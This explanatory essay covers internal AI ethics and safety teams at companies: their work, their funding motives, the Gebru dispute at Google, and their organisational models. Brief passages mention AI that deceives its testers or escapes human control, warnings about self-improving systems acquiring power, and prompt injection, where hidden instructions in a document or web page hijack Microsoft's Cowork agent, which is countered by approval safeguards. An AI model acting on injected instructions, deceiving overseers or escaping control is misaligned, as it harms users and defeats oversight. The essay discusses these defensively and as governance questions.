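# AI ethics teams inside companies: public criticism of the employer, business goals, and how the role is organised

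## What is an internal AI ethics team, and who pays for it?

An AI ethics team is a group of employees assigned to find, study or reduce harms from their own company's AI systems. Many companies call this a "responsible-AI team". For example, a hiring tool might rank women lower, a face-recognition service might fail on dark skin, or a chatbot might repeat slurs. AI safety teams do related work at the companies that build the most capable models, studying dangerous behaviour, misuse and loss of human control.

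Outsiders believe both kinds of team partly because they can say unwelcome things about the company, but the company sets their budget. Older industries have had the same problem. The journalist Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, pointed out that independent experts are sceptical of researchers who study toxicity or pollution with a chemical or mining company's money. Corporate researchers have been central to the study of AI's harms almost from the start, and few universities or charities can match the companies' salaries, data and computing power.

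### What the teams produce

An internal AI ethics team mostly produces ordinary technical and office work. Many of the well-documented examples come from Google, where Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru led a research group called Ethical AI.

- Bias tests compare how a system treats different groups of people. At the startup Clarifai, staff found that their filter for nudity and violence was more likely to flag pictures of people of colour, who appeared more often in the pornography and other material used to train it.
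- Documentation records what a system is good for and where it fails. In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced Model Cards, which list the conditions under which a model is likely to be accurate or to falter. Google's cloud division published them for its own products, rather like nutrition labels.
- Launch reviews settle whether a product goes out, and in what form. Microsoft and Amazon offered face recognition for more or less any use. Google, with help from its ethics team, launched a service that recognised only public figures and offered it only to media customers it had vetted.
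- Advice to product staff can be as small as a conversation. Gmail's Smart Reply feature, which suggests short answers to emails, defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. A member of the ethics team had a quiet chat with an engineer on the project, more talks followed, and the product team took gendered pronouns out.
- Research papers reach outsiders. In 2018 Gebru, then at Microsoft, and Joy Buolamwini of MIT showed that services from IBM and Microsoft for detecting gender in photographs were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women.
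- Public statements draw on all of this. When a reporter asked in 2019 whether Google's new language model would pick up sexist patterns, Jeff Dean, the head of research, said the company looked for such things and cited the work of people like Mitchell and Gebru.

Testing for bias can require improvisation, because companies often hold no data on their users' race or gender, while much of the academic work on fairness assumes that they do. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who did AI ethics work at eight technology companies. At one social media company, the team measured inequality between individual users' experiences and tried to reduce it, on the theory that this would also narrow gaps between demographic groups. Others used language, region or postcode as a proxy for the missing demographic data.

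### How the teams arose

Corporate ethics programmes are older than AI. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* cites a study of companies in the 1994 Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US firms. Most had adopted low-cost measures such as ethics codes, but the extent to which they acted on those measures varied widely. Companies later followed a similar sequence with privacy and diversity work. They published principles, then created dedicated jobs, and then had to ask whether those jobs were achieving anything.

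AI ethics work began in academia. In 2014 a small group of researchers started an annual workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Moritz Hardt, one of its founders, told Simonite that people thought the subject was silly because they believed humans were biased and algorithms were not. In 2016 the workshop sold out a hall at New York University's law school, with staff from the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission in the audience. Microsoft and Google were its only corporate sponsors. That year Google also published its first paper on fairness, about how a system that predicts loan defaults, for example, could treat different groups equally. Managers had delayed the paper for months while they debated whether the company should address the subject publicly at all. Mitchell joined Google that year and formed the ethics group in late 2017.

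In 2018, Google employees pressed their leaders to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone surveillance footage with machine learning, and more than 1,000 researchers signed a letter in support. Google said it would not renew the contract and announced seven principles for its AI work. One required projects to be "socially beneficial". The company also ruled out work on weapons or surveillance but left itself free to do other defence work. Microsoft published six vaguer principles. Both companies set up internal reviews meant to reject unethical cloud-computing deals. By 2019, DeepMind, Spotify and Twitter had joined them in sponsoring a conference that had grown partly out of the workshop.

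The work then slowly changed from a volunteer effort into a formal job. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do it. In the early studies, individual advocates improvised. Developers came across bias by accident or raised it in casual conversation, and some had instructions to deal with public scandals instead of looking for problems. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialist engineers, designers and policy analysts with established testing procedures. For some staff, good documentation now counts towards their performance targets.

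That is probably real progress, though the evidence is skewed. Most of the studies rely on interviews with practitioners, who may see more order in their work than an observer would, and five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research. More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review report that companies give this work lower priority for resources than other AI development.

### How safety teams differ

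Ethics teams grew out of research on discrimination by systems already in use in lending, bail, hiring and photography. Safety teams grew out of concern about AI that did not exist yet and would be capable enough to deceive the people running it, escape their control, or help someone build a weapon. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, both said they existed partly to develop advanced AI safely.

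People working on AI ethics and people working on AI safety have not always shared priorities. After a large AI conference in 2016, Gebru wrote, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world", and said she was worried instead about groupthink, insularity and arrogance among AI researchers. The same division exists inside companies. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) quotes a practitioner who found that colleagues devoted to AI safety could be persuaded to care about fairness only by arguments about long-term benefit, not by arguments about compliance.

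Safety researchers and ethics researchers face much the same conflict when they criticise their employer publicly. A report that a model deceives its testers and a report that it treats Black users worse are both evidence against something the employer wants to sell. If anything, safety researchers depend on the company more, because much of their work requires models that nobody outside it can access.

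### How common they are, and what companies call them now

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, is the broadest recent count and covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. About 44 per cent said publicly that they had an AI strategy, 40 per cent reported oversight by the board or a committee, and 31 per cent claimed a team or other resource dedicated to AI governance. Only 3.8 per cent claimed an AI ethics committee, and 2.5 per cent an AI safety and security taskforce. Among companies worth $50 billion or more, 16.4 per cent reported independent AI ethics resources, compared with 6 per cent of the smallest companies.

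These figures count only what companies disclose, so they omit any team that its employer never mentions. They may also overstate staffing, because a "resource" may be one data protection officer with extra duties. The sample includes energy and property firms as well as technology companies, so few of those safety taskforces are likely to resemble the research teams at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Businesses are moving away from the word "ethics", according to Computer Weekly's *The rise (or not) of AI ethics officers*, because it suggests a particular morality, which is awkward for a multinational with staff and customers in many cultures. They talk about "responsible AI" instead, and most want to hire for "AI governance". Dedicated ethics officers remain rare outside the large technology vendors. According to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, companies usually give the work to existing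 employees first, then hire managers, often from a field such as privacy.

Job titles are a poor guide to who works on AI ethics. The interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) included people with the titles "Researcher", "Engineer" and "Program Manager". Some belonged to responsible-AI teams, and others to trust and safety or civic integrity, the departments that handle abuse and political manipulation on online platforms. Still, the newer names probably shape expectations. A governance lead makes sure the company follows its rules, and few executives would expect that person to publish papers on the company's failings.

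### Why companies pay

These teams rarely bring in revenue. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees, who had worked on a team with its own managers, engineers and designers, said, "We had all of that stuff, but we didn't have a product." The budget therefore depends on what executives think the work is worth to them. In 2023, Wang and colleagues interviewed 16 people at 13 companies who had seen or made these funding decisions. They asked about funding, so the link between a company's motive for funding a team and its attitude towards public criticism is partly inferred, but the interviews support it considerably.

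Fear of bad press came up in every interview. Several practitioners found it useful to show managers a list of other companies' failures, and one called this the most effective argument available. A company that funds an ethics team for this reason wants the team to find problems before journalists do and fix them quietly, so a critical paper by its own staff is the kind of publicity it was trying to avoid. One participant at a social media company said their employer was so nervous about criticism that it would not talk publicly even about its good work.

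Nearly all of them also mentioned the law. One participant's account suggests that even a company that follows the rules has reason to worry about criticism. Bad publicity makes lawsuits more likely, and even a weak lawsuit can reach discovery, where each side has to hand over internal documents and embarrassing things may come out. The same person described companies that were unsure whether doing ethics work creates legal risk. A lawyer with these concerns would see an internal memo about a biased product as a risk, and a published version as a greater one.

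Product quality is a gentler motive with a similar result. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff could get changes made by presenting a harm as a defect or a regulatory problem, but struggled to persuade product teams to act on anything else. They call this "minimum viable ethics". Companies mostly keep bug reports private, so an executive who thinks of bias as a kind of bug may fund the testing generously and not understand why anyone wants to publish the results.

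Criticism from its own ethics team can help a company by making it more credible to regulators. One of Wang and colleagues' participants said that stricter requirements are likely to follow if companies fail to act voluntarily. A company that publishes its own failures has better evidence that it can police itself. Mitchell made this argument to Google's executives when they wanted a critical paper withdrawn, but she did not persuade them. Companies presumably stop tolerating criticism when it suggests that their self-policing is not working.

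Other employers are thinking of customers. A bank needs people to trust it, and a small hiring-software firm told Wang and colleagues that it would win no business without the trust of underserved communities. Some wanted to distinguish themselves from larger technology companies that had visibly cut their ethics teams. Such a company has much more reason to welcome research on the industry's general problems than research on its own product.

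Recruitment seems to have been one of Google's motives. The company sponsored conferences, gave grants and hired some of the field's best-known researchers, though recruitment is not among the six themes that Wang and colleagues drew from their interviews. People with academic reputations expect to publish, including results their employer dislikes, so a team funded to attract them has more room to criticise the company than one funded for most other reasons. The company can easily lose the goodwill it gains this way. After both leaders of Google's Ethical AI group were forced out (Google maintains that Gebru resigned), Dean acknowledged a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

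Some executives believe in the work. One chief executive was inspired by an academic conference on fairness. In a small firm with united leaders, or a very hierarchical one, that belief can be enough to get a team funded, and a leader who holds it might tolerate a lot of public criticism. The funding lasts as long as that leader stays in charge and the company can afford it; several participants had watched support for the work shrink when the economy worsened. Pressure from the press and the law, the two pressures that came up most often, leads to steadier funding, but a company that funds a team for those reasons has the least reason to want its employees criticising it in public.

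## What do people think such a team is for?

People inside and outside technology companies disagree about what an AI ethics team is for. Ahlawat and colleagues describe these teams' mandate and decision-making power as precarious, which leaves room for competing views. Some people think the team should find harms and fix them. Others want it to build review procedures, publish independent research, or warn the public about problems that insiders foresee. Sceptics think it exists mainly to make the company look good.

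To compare these views, suppose a company is six weeks from launching software that shortlists job applicants. It tests the software on 100 men, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 women, of whom 60 are qualified. The software shortlists 30 of the qualified men (60 per cent) but only 27 of the qualified women (45 per cent).

### Finding harms and fixing them

Sarah Bird, Microsoft's Chief Product Officer of Responsible AI, leads a team that identifies emerging risks, creates ways to test for them, and builds mitigations and controls, according to Microsoft's profile of her. Bird has helped ship products such as GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers.

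People who hold this view argue that a harm stops only when somebody changes the product. If hiring software wrongly rejects a woman, an accurate paper about her rejection doesn't help her. Engineers inside the company can retrain the model on better data and test it again before anyone uses it to apply for a job. Kathy Baxter, who started the AI ethics team at the business software company Salesforce, told VentureBeat that her colleagues ask product teams where their training data will come from, what biases it has, and how to reduce unintended consequences.

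A team that works this way may come to notice only the problems it knows how to fix, or settle for a fix that doesn't work. In the hiring example, the obvious step is to delete the applicant's sex from the data. Deng found practitioners doing much the same in a 2022 study, summarised in a later review by Deng and colleagues. Deleting the applicant's sex often fails because other details, such as a career break or a women's college, can reveal it.

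Sometimes a company can't adequately fix a product. Brookings' *If not AI ethicists like Timnit Gebru* recounts that Amazon scrapped an AI recruiting tool because it could not remedy the tool's bias against women. An engineer could argue that scrapping a product is also an engineering decision, and that companies learn through testing when they have to do it. That is a fair argument if the team can stop a launch, but if it can only make recommendations, a manager with a deadline will probably prefer a partial fix.

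### Must a critic offer a solution?

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the best-known and most disputed version of the engineering view in December 2020. Gebru had just lost her job in a conflict over a paper she had co-written about the risks of large language models (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Dean wrote that highlighting risks without giving researchers and developers methods to understand and mitigate them "misses the mark on helping with these problems" (quoted in Information Age, 2020).

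Dean made two complaints about the paper. The first was that it left out relevant work. In an email to staff, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, he objected that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later research showing much greater efficiencies. He also said it raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. The second complaint was that a paper about risks should help solve them.

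There is a reasonable case for both. If engineers have already cut the energy a model needs, a paper that gives only the older figure misleads readers about the size of the problem. A commenter on Hacker News suggested that the paper could have discussed training a large model once and then adapting it for many tasks, which reduces the total energy used. Another argued that the problems had been known for years, that plenty of papers explored how to mitigate them, and that a paper with no new problems and no solutions shouldn't be a paper. These anonymous remarks carry no authority, but the argument is serious. A company that pays people to reduce harm can also reasonably ask them what it should do next.

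The first objection is that Google may have applied its review standards inconsistently. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist, said that the company's reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". His experience may not have been typical, but if it was, Google applied an unusual standard to a paper that criticised an important line of its research. Missing citations are also among the easiest faults to correct.

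Identifying a problem is also useful when no one knows how to fix it. Brookings credits the work of Gebru and Joy Buolamwini on face recognition with prompting moratoriums on the technology. A city or company that learns how often a system misidentifies Black women can stop using it, even if no one knows how to lower the error rate.

For some harms, the remedy is to build something else or nothing at all. According to Information Age, the disputed paper argued that researchers were working on models that manipulate language when they could have been working on systems that understand it. If that is right, filters and cleaner datasets would not help, and the only remedy is to redirect the effort. People inside companies raise this concern too. Baxter said the first thing her team and Salesforce's product staff consider is whether a product should exist at all.

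Other critics called the paper one-sided because it covered the risks of language models and not their benefits. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and one of its authors, answered them in Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper*. She said that researchers choose their question, and that she and her co-authors wanted to gather the risks in one place, not ask whether the benefits outweigh them, because most work on language models already dwelt on the benefits. She added that a language model is not a specific application, and that people can weigh its benefits against its risks only once they know what someone is using it for.

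This is a good answer to people who wanted more about benefits, but a weaker one to Dean's complaint about omitted research, because existing mitigations affect how large a risk is, and that was part of what the authors were asking. Bender did have practical suggestions. In the same interview, she proposed that papers report the computing time and electricity used to produce their results, to encourage less wasteful methods.

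Dean's standard makes sense as an instruction to an engineering team. But if the company used it to decide what employees may publish, it would release papers about harms it knew how to fix and hold back papers about harms it didn't, which are the ones outsiders most need to hear about.

### Building reviews that do not depend on heroes

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, calls responsible AI a "continuous discipline" in the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Over the past year, Microsoft rewrote its Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal requirements for AI products. From July 2025 to June 2026, its staff supported more than 450 reviews of what it calls "sensitive uses" and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) similarly describes the company's work as governing, mapping,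 measuring and managing risks. Alice Xiang told VentureBeat that Sony's process starts before anyone has written code. Staff must submit information about the AI products they are building, and an ethics office assesses it.

This approach is attractive because it doesn't depend on individual advocates, who burn out, change jobs or lose arguments with their managers. For example, a rule requiring a fairness test before any hiring product launches still applies when the one person who would have insisted on the test is away.

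But staff can follow a procedure without thinking. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners feared that a lack of time and money was turning their work into a "check-the-box" exercise. Companies in regulated fields, including human resources, often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Balayn and colleagues found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what they meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair.

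In the hiring example, suppose the software also shortlists 6 of the 50 unqualified men and 9 of the 40 unqualified women. It has now shortlisted 36 of the 100 men and 36 of the 100 women. A test for disparate impact compares these overall rates, so the software passes. A test for equal opportunity compares only the qualified applicants, whose rates differ by 15 percentage points. Staff whose checklist requires only the first test would follow the rules and still approve the product.

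Defenders of process can reply that it is easier to improve a bad checklist than to replace a missing expert. Once someone notices the problem, the company can require both tests for every later product. This works if someone competent reads the results and can delay a launch because of them. Microsoft's totals show that its staff carry out many reviews, but judging how much the reviews matter also requires knowing how many changed or stopped a product.

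### Finding out what is true and publishing it

Deep Ganguli founded the societal impacts team at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In Field (2025), *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, Ganguli said the team's job was to find "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise, then share them with both Anthropic's leaders and the public. Gebru similarly told VentureBeat that researchers should be able to criticise their company openly, and named Microsoft Research as a good example of a group with some distance from the rest of its company.

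The main reason to do this research inside a company is access to its data and systems. Brookings, which receives donations from Google and Facebook, gives the example of whether YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers. Academics without YouTube's data could not account for recommendations based on a person's viewing history, or see whether people often followed recommendations towards extreme videos. They also could not change the algorithm to see what would happen. When outsiders publish criticism, companies tend to dispute their methods without mentioning that better methods would require the companies' help. In the hiring example, an outsider could send in invented CVs and count the rejections, but only an insider could look at the training data to find out why they were rejected.

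Insiders' findings are also worth publishing because the public may rank the same harms differently. In another study from Deng's review, Jakesch and colleagues (2022) compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of the US public and found that the public gave more weight to transparency, accountability and privacy. A team that reports only to its own managers may leave those views out.

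Meredith Whittaker doubts that research under corporate control can tell the public what it needs to know. She left Google in 2019, saying that it had retaliated against her activism and forced her to abandon her work on AI ethics; Google denied retaliating, according to Time. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she argues that a few companies own the data and computing power that modern AI depends on, which lets them shape what people know about it. She compares this with the US military's influence over science during the Cold War, including the punishment of dissenters. If she is right, a company can shape public knowledge without falsifying anything, by deciding which questions get data and staff and which papers are published.

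Anthropic has kept some of that control. Ganguli's team had nine people in a company of more than 2,000 when Field visited, and its work needed the company's approval. Still, the team had published findings that embarrassed the company. For example, it reported that a network of bots was trying to use Claude to produce spam and that Anthropic's safety systems had missed it. Ganguli said that in four years he had never felt unsupported by the company's leaders.

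That is decent evidence that the team had real freedom. But Anthropic could do something about the spam problem, and it improved its detection afterwards. Publishing a finding that made customers doubt the product, with no fix to announce, would take more freedom.

### Telling people what insiders see first

In March 2026, Anthropic brought Ganguli's team, its economists and the group that stress-tests its models into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic expects far more dramatic AI progress over the next two years, and it wants the institute to inform the world by "reporting candidly" on what the company is learning as it builds these systems. One question Anthropic raised at the launch was who in the world should be told if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

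Several employees of AI companies think the public needs warnings the companies don't control. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Fortune (2026), former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon wrote on social media in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence.

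Insiders can see what a model does months before anyone else, and governments can't prepare for something they have never heard of. Early warning matters more for some harms than for others. If the hiring software goes on sale, somebody can measure the damage later and perhaps compensate the women it rejected. Coxon was describing systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. By the time outsiders had proof of that kind of harm, it might be too late to act.

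Outsiders often can't check these warnings. A second article in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon gave no screenshots, emails or specific examples of leaders ignoring danger, and proposed no legislation or better way of doing research. The complaint about remedies is close to Dean's standard and has the same weakness, because a person can be right about a danger without knowing what law to pass. The complaint about evidence is much stronger, since a reader who has only Coxon's word can't easily tell an informed warning from a sincere mistake.

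People who give such warnings can reply that the companies forbid them to provide the evidence. The signatories of the 2024 letter said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. This explains why a warning may be vague, but the warning is still just as hard to check. Deng and colleagues cite two groups of researchers who want employees to have accessible ways to raise concerns outside the company when internal channels fail. A regulator or an evaluator with a duty of confidentiality could examine the evidence without publishing it.

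Warnings from a company's own institute have a different weakness, which is that they can also promote the company. Anthropic says that extremely powerful AI is coming far sooner than many people think, which may well be true but also makes its products sound impressive. Outsiders would learn more from Clark's institute if it sometimes reported dangers that reflected badly on Anthropic in particular.

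### Making the company look good

Gebru told VentureBeat that people should be sceptical of anything labelled "ethics" from a corporation, because it "serves as PR". Whittaker, who then led the AI Now Institute, said that "you never see these companies picking ethics over revenue", a remark the institute has republished.

The charge is usually called ethics washing. *How Can We Know if You are Serious* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) defines it as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match the signal. The definition is based on behaviour because outsiders can observe what a company does but can't know what its executives intend. Under this definition, a company that behaves badly but never mentions ethics is not guilty of ethics washing.

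Their main example is an advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 to help it apply its AI principles. The members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year, and Google's developers were free to ignore their advice. Google dissolved the council after nine days because of criticism of its membership. On this account, the members lacked power because of their place in the organisation, however thoughtful and sincere they might have been.

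*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, an interview study, found that internal teams were largely short of resources and lacked the authority to act on problems they had identified, according to a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2024 in which organisations sometimes adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations.

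Whittaker's "never" is probably too strong, because some products have changed. Google, for example, limited its face-recognition service, which presumably cost it some sales. Bender also defended the staff, telling Tech Brew that dismissing all corporate ethics work does a disservice to researchers who are doing it very well.

Neither reply settles whether a given team matters, because a company can make a few cheap changes and employ excellent people for show. Biddle and colleagues offer a better test. They ask whether the team has power, meaning that it can get other parts of the company to do things they would not otherwise have done. Drawing on a theory of organisations from 1971, they give three conditions:

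- The team helps the company cope with uncertainty, for instance by influencing what it develops and releases.
- The company could not easily replace the team's expertise.
- The team is central enough that removing it would seriously disrupt the company's work.

The advisory council failed this test, while a review team that can block the hiring software would probably pass. The test is less useful for judging a research group, which might have no influence on products and still publish findings that regulators act on. It also doesn't measure how well a powerful team uses its power.

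### Where the practitioners agree

Gebru, Mitchell, Baxter and Xiang told VentureBeat that an ethics team needs the support of senior executives. Xiang wanted the technical, legal and business leaders to agree on the work, and Gebru stressed that the team itself must have some power. Mitchell said nearly everyone she knew in the field also thought it essential to involve, from the start, a diverse group of people who feel able to speak openly.

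People disagree about how compatible AI ethics work is with making money. Xiang said that her team's goal was the "long-term sustainable development of these AI businesses", and that people wrongly assume AI ethics is only about slowing technology down. Baxter said that she was not trying to catch anyone out and that the work was about trade-offs. Despite her history with Google, Mitchell still thought ethical AI work was possible in industry, and described profit as one more value for a company to consider.

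Gebru thought it important that people do this work inside companies, but didn't believe it was possible without strong labour and whistleblower protection laws. Whittaker has more faith in employees acting together, and told Silicon Republic that workers need to build enough power to keep pushing back when companies retaliate against people who speak up. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven supports her view, since the pressure came from ordinary employees, not an ethics team.

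These positions partly reflect each person's situation at the time. Baxter and Xiang were running corporate teams when they spoke. Gebru, Mitchell and Whittaker had all left Google on bad terms, which makes Mitchell's optimism more striking.

### The hiring software under each view

The table uses the invented example again. The last row shows what sceptics predict a company would want from its team. Nobody proposes it as a good way to run one.

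| View | First week | At launch | In public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Reproduce the gap, look for its cause, try several fixes | Release the software if a fix works, and advise against release if none does | Perhaps a technical note about the fix |
| Process | Record the problem, give someone responsibility for it, find out why earlier checks missed it | Hold the software until it meets a written limit, and record who approved it | The standard and a summary of the test results |
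| Independent research | Run a larger test and compare other hiring models | Give managers the findings and leave the decision to them | A full paper, whether or not a fix exists |
| Early warning | Find out who plans to use the software, and how soon | Tell senior managers that silence is not an option if they go ahead | A prompt warning to customers and regulators |
| Reputation | Ask the lawyers and press office who knows about the gap | Release on schedule with a statement about fairness | Publicity for the team, and nothing about the gap |

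Engineering and process are easy to combine. Microsoft employs both Bird and Crampton, and a fix for one hiring product can become a required test for the next. Research can help both, as it did when Anthropic improved its spam detection. Even a concern for reputation can be compatible with honesty, because a company can earn a good reputation by deserving it. Ganguli gave the public's trust as one of his reasons for telling the truth.

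Research and early warning conflict over timing. The test in the example covered only 110 qualified people. Even if the software treated qualified men and women alike, chance would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. A careful researcher would want to test several thousand more applicants before publishing, but someone who knew a large employer was about to start using the software might think it wrong to wait.

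Reviewing products internally and publishing the findings conflict over confidentiality. Reviewers need engineers to write down problems frankly, and engineers will write down less if they expect to read it in a newspaper. Computer security researchers have partly solved this, often by giving a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. An ethics team could do the same with the hiring software, but only if the company gave up its right to stop the paper.

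Another way to reduce the conflict is to divide the work between organisations. Whittaker predicted to Simonite that the split between work at outside institutes and work inside companies would become clearer. Employees could then fix products and leave the criticism to outsiders. The drawback, which Brookings identified, is that outsiders can't see the data behind the systems they criticise.

The views differ most when the engineers have run out of ways to close the gap, the reviewers have recorded their objection, and the company decides to launch anyway. By Dean's standard, the lack of a mitigation would count against a paper. On Ganguli's account of the job, the team should still publish. Gebru doubts that employees can do that kind of work without legal protection.

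## How do companies organise the role?

An ethics team's position in the company largely determines whether it can delay a launch or publish an unwelcome paper. Staff who work beside the engineers hear about a new product while it is still being planned, but their manager wants it released. Those in a research laboratory can study the product for months, but may not hear about it until launch day. Companies have tried six main arrangements, and large companies often combine several.

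Experts mostly favour dividing the role between a central team and business units. MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 12 experts whether companies should manage responsible AI from one central function. *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* reports that half agreed, but 11 of the 12 described a mixture in which a central team sets the standards and is accountable for them, while business units do most of the work.

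### Specialists inside product teams

An embedded specialist works in the division that builds the product. That division usually pays the specialist's salary, and its managers set the targets and deadlines. The specialist sees problems early, when they are easy to fix, and can often get a change made by talking to a colleague.

Salesforce moved its whole ethics office closer to this model. Paula Goldman took charge of the new Office of Ethical and Humane Use in January 2019 and reported to Tony Prophet, who ran the company's Office of Equality. In 2021 Salesforce moved the ethics office into its product organisation, VentureBeat reported at the time. Some of the office's staff worked closely with particular product lines.

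In a submission to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Salesforce (2025) said that product managers in its ethics office lead a "Trusted AI Review" of each product. They work with the product's developers to establish what it is for, who will use it and how it could hurt people. They then estimate each risk with and without safeguards. If they doubt that a safeguard works, a separate testing team checks it.

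Salesforce says this work has changed products. By September 2024 its staff had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, and outsiders had run two more. It also says that work with one partner firm cut the share of biased outputs from 69 per cent to 4 per cent, although Salesforce chose the example and the result depends on how hard the test was.

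By February 2026, Paula Goldman was both Salesforce's Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer and an executive vice-president of Product, according to the company's *Paula Goldman, EVP, Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer*. The product role probably helps her ethics office get engineers to act, but it also means that the person best placed to object to a launch shares responsibility for the products. Salesforce says an advisory council guides the office in its "recommendations to leadership", which suggests that other executives make the final decisions.

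Ethics specialists embedded in a division rarely publish more than technical notes and success stories. When they fail, it is typically because they have come to share the division's view of what is urgent. A specialist who has spent a year helping to build hiring software will find it hard to argue, a week before launch, that nobody should use it.

### A central governance office

A central AI ethics office writes rules for the whole company and reviews products against them. It reports to senior executives and gets its budget from headquarters, so a product manager can't easily cut its funding. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI is the best-documented example.

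Microsoft staff must notify the office of any "sensitive use", according to the company's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A use is sensitive if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Software that shortlists job applicants would presumably meet the first test. Staff have made more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in the year to June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). More than 30 per cent of that year's cases involved AI agents or other systems that act with some autonomy.

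Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that sends emails and manages calendars. Reviewers and the company's red team identified the main risks, including hidden instructions in a document or web page that could hijack the agent. The product team then tested for those risks and added safeguards. For example, Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft released it to a limited group in late March 2026 and more widely in June.

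Microsoft's responsible-AI office has support at several levels of the company. Specialists called responsible-AI champions work inside the product groups. A council led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, holds oversight meetings every quarter. Responsible-AI leaders also regularly brief a committee of the board of directors. This network remains, but in 2023 Microsoft closed Ethics and Society, a smaller team that worked directly with product designers.

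How much the office can stop is less clear. Microsoft says it provides "guidance" on sensitive uses, and Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) called the service "hands-on counseling", both of which suggest an advisory role. But Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that the company claimed to have declined to build and deploy some AI applications. Most likely, the office can block a product when senior executives agree with it.

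MIT Sloan Management Review warned that a central team without clear decision rights will have responsibility but "none of the authority needed to be successful". It added that an office covering every use of AI becomes a bottleneck, while one covering only recognised AI projects misses the rest. Microsoft averages about ten reviews of generative AI products every working day, which it counts separately from sensitive uses. To handle this volume, the company asks staff a few factual questions about a product and automatically assigns the requirements that apply. This is sensible, but it relies on staff describing their own product accurately and could encourage the box-ticking that practitioners already fear.

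Central offices do publish. They release standards, totals and selected case studies, and these tend to show the system working.

### A research group apart from the business

A research group has its own budget and usually reports to a head of research or a founder. It chooses many of its own questions and often studies products after their release. Microsoft Research, where Gebru did her work on face analysis, is one example.

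Managers rarely assigned projects to Anthropic's societal impacts team when Field visited in 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, once messaged Deep Ganguli to suggest studying AI's effects on the economy, not realising the team was already discussing it. Ganguli met the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, once a month, but did not speak to Amodei regularly.

The same distance limited the team's influence. A research group can't give engineers orders, and most of the team's members wanted Anthropic to make more use of their research in its models and products. Their most influential work inside the company was probably Clio, a tool that groups users' conversations by topic so that staff can see how people use Claude without reading individual chats. Other departments adopted it, and it became part of Anthropic's safety monitoring.

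The team has since been absorbed into the Anthropic Institute, which gave it a more senior backer in Clark, the co-founder who runs the institute and has the title Head of Public Benefit. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the institute at around 30 people. Anthropic gave its lobbying and policy work to a separate department under Sarah Heck. This separation is useful because readers have less reason to trust research from people who are trying to influence legislation.

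Anthropic has also let outsiders choose some of the questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies and analysed data that Anthropic collected for them. This partly answers Whittaker's complaint about corporate control of research, but Anthropic still holds the conversations and decides whom to work with.

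Separate research groups can publish full papers, usually subject to the company's approval. When these groups fail, it is often because managers block a paper, or allow it and then carry on as before. The second failure is harder to notice from outside.

### A research group paired with a review office

Sony announced at the end of 2020 that it would screen all its AI products for ethical risks, and in 2021 it set up two teams. One, in its Sony AI division, researches fairness and transparency. The other, the Ethics Office at corporate headquarters, assesses products across the whole group, partly through Sony's existing compliance procedures. Xiang told VentureBeat that the two teams should be closely integrated.

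The two teams can make up for each other's weaknesses, because reviewers see which problems keep coming up and researchers have time to solve them. For instance, many companies test face recognition on photographs collected from the internet without permission. In November 2025, Sony's researchers published in *Nature* a collection of about 10,000 photographs, taken with the subjects' consent, that anyone can use to test image systems for bias. A review office alone probably would not have produced it.

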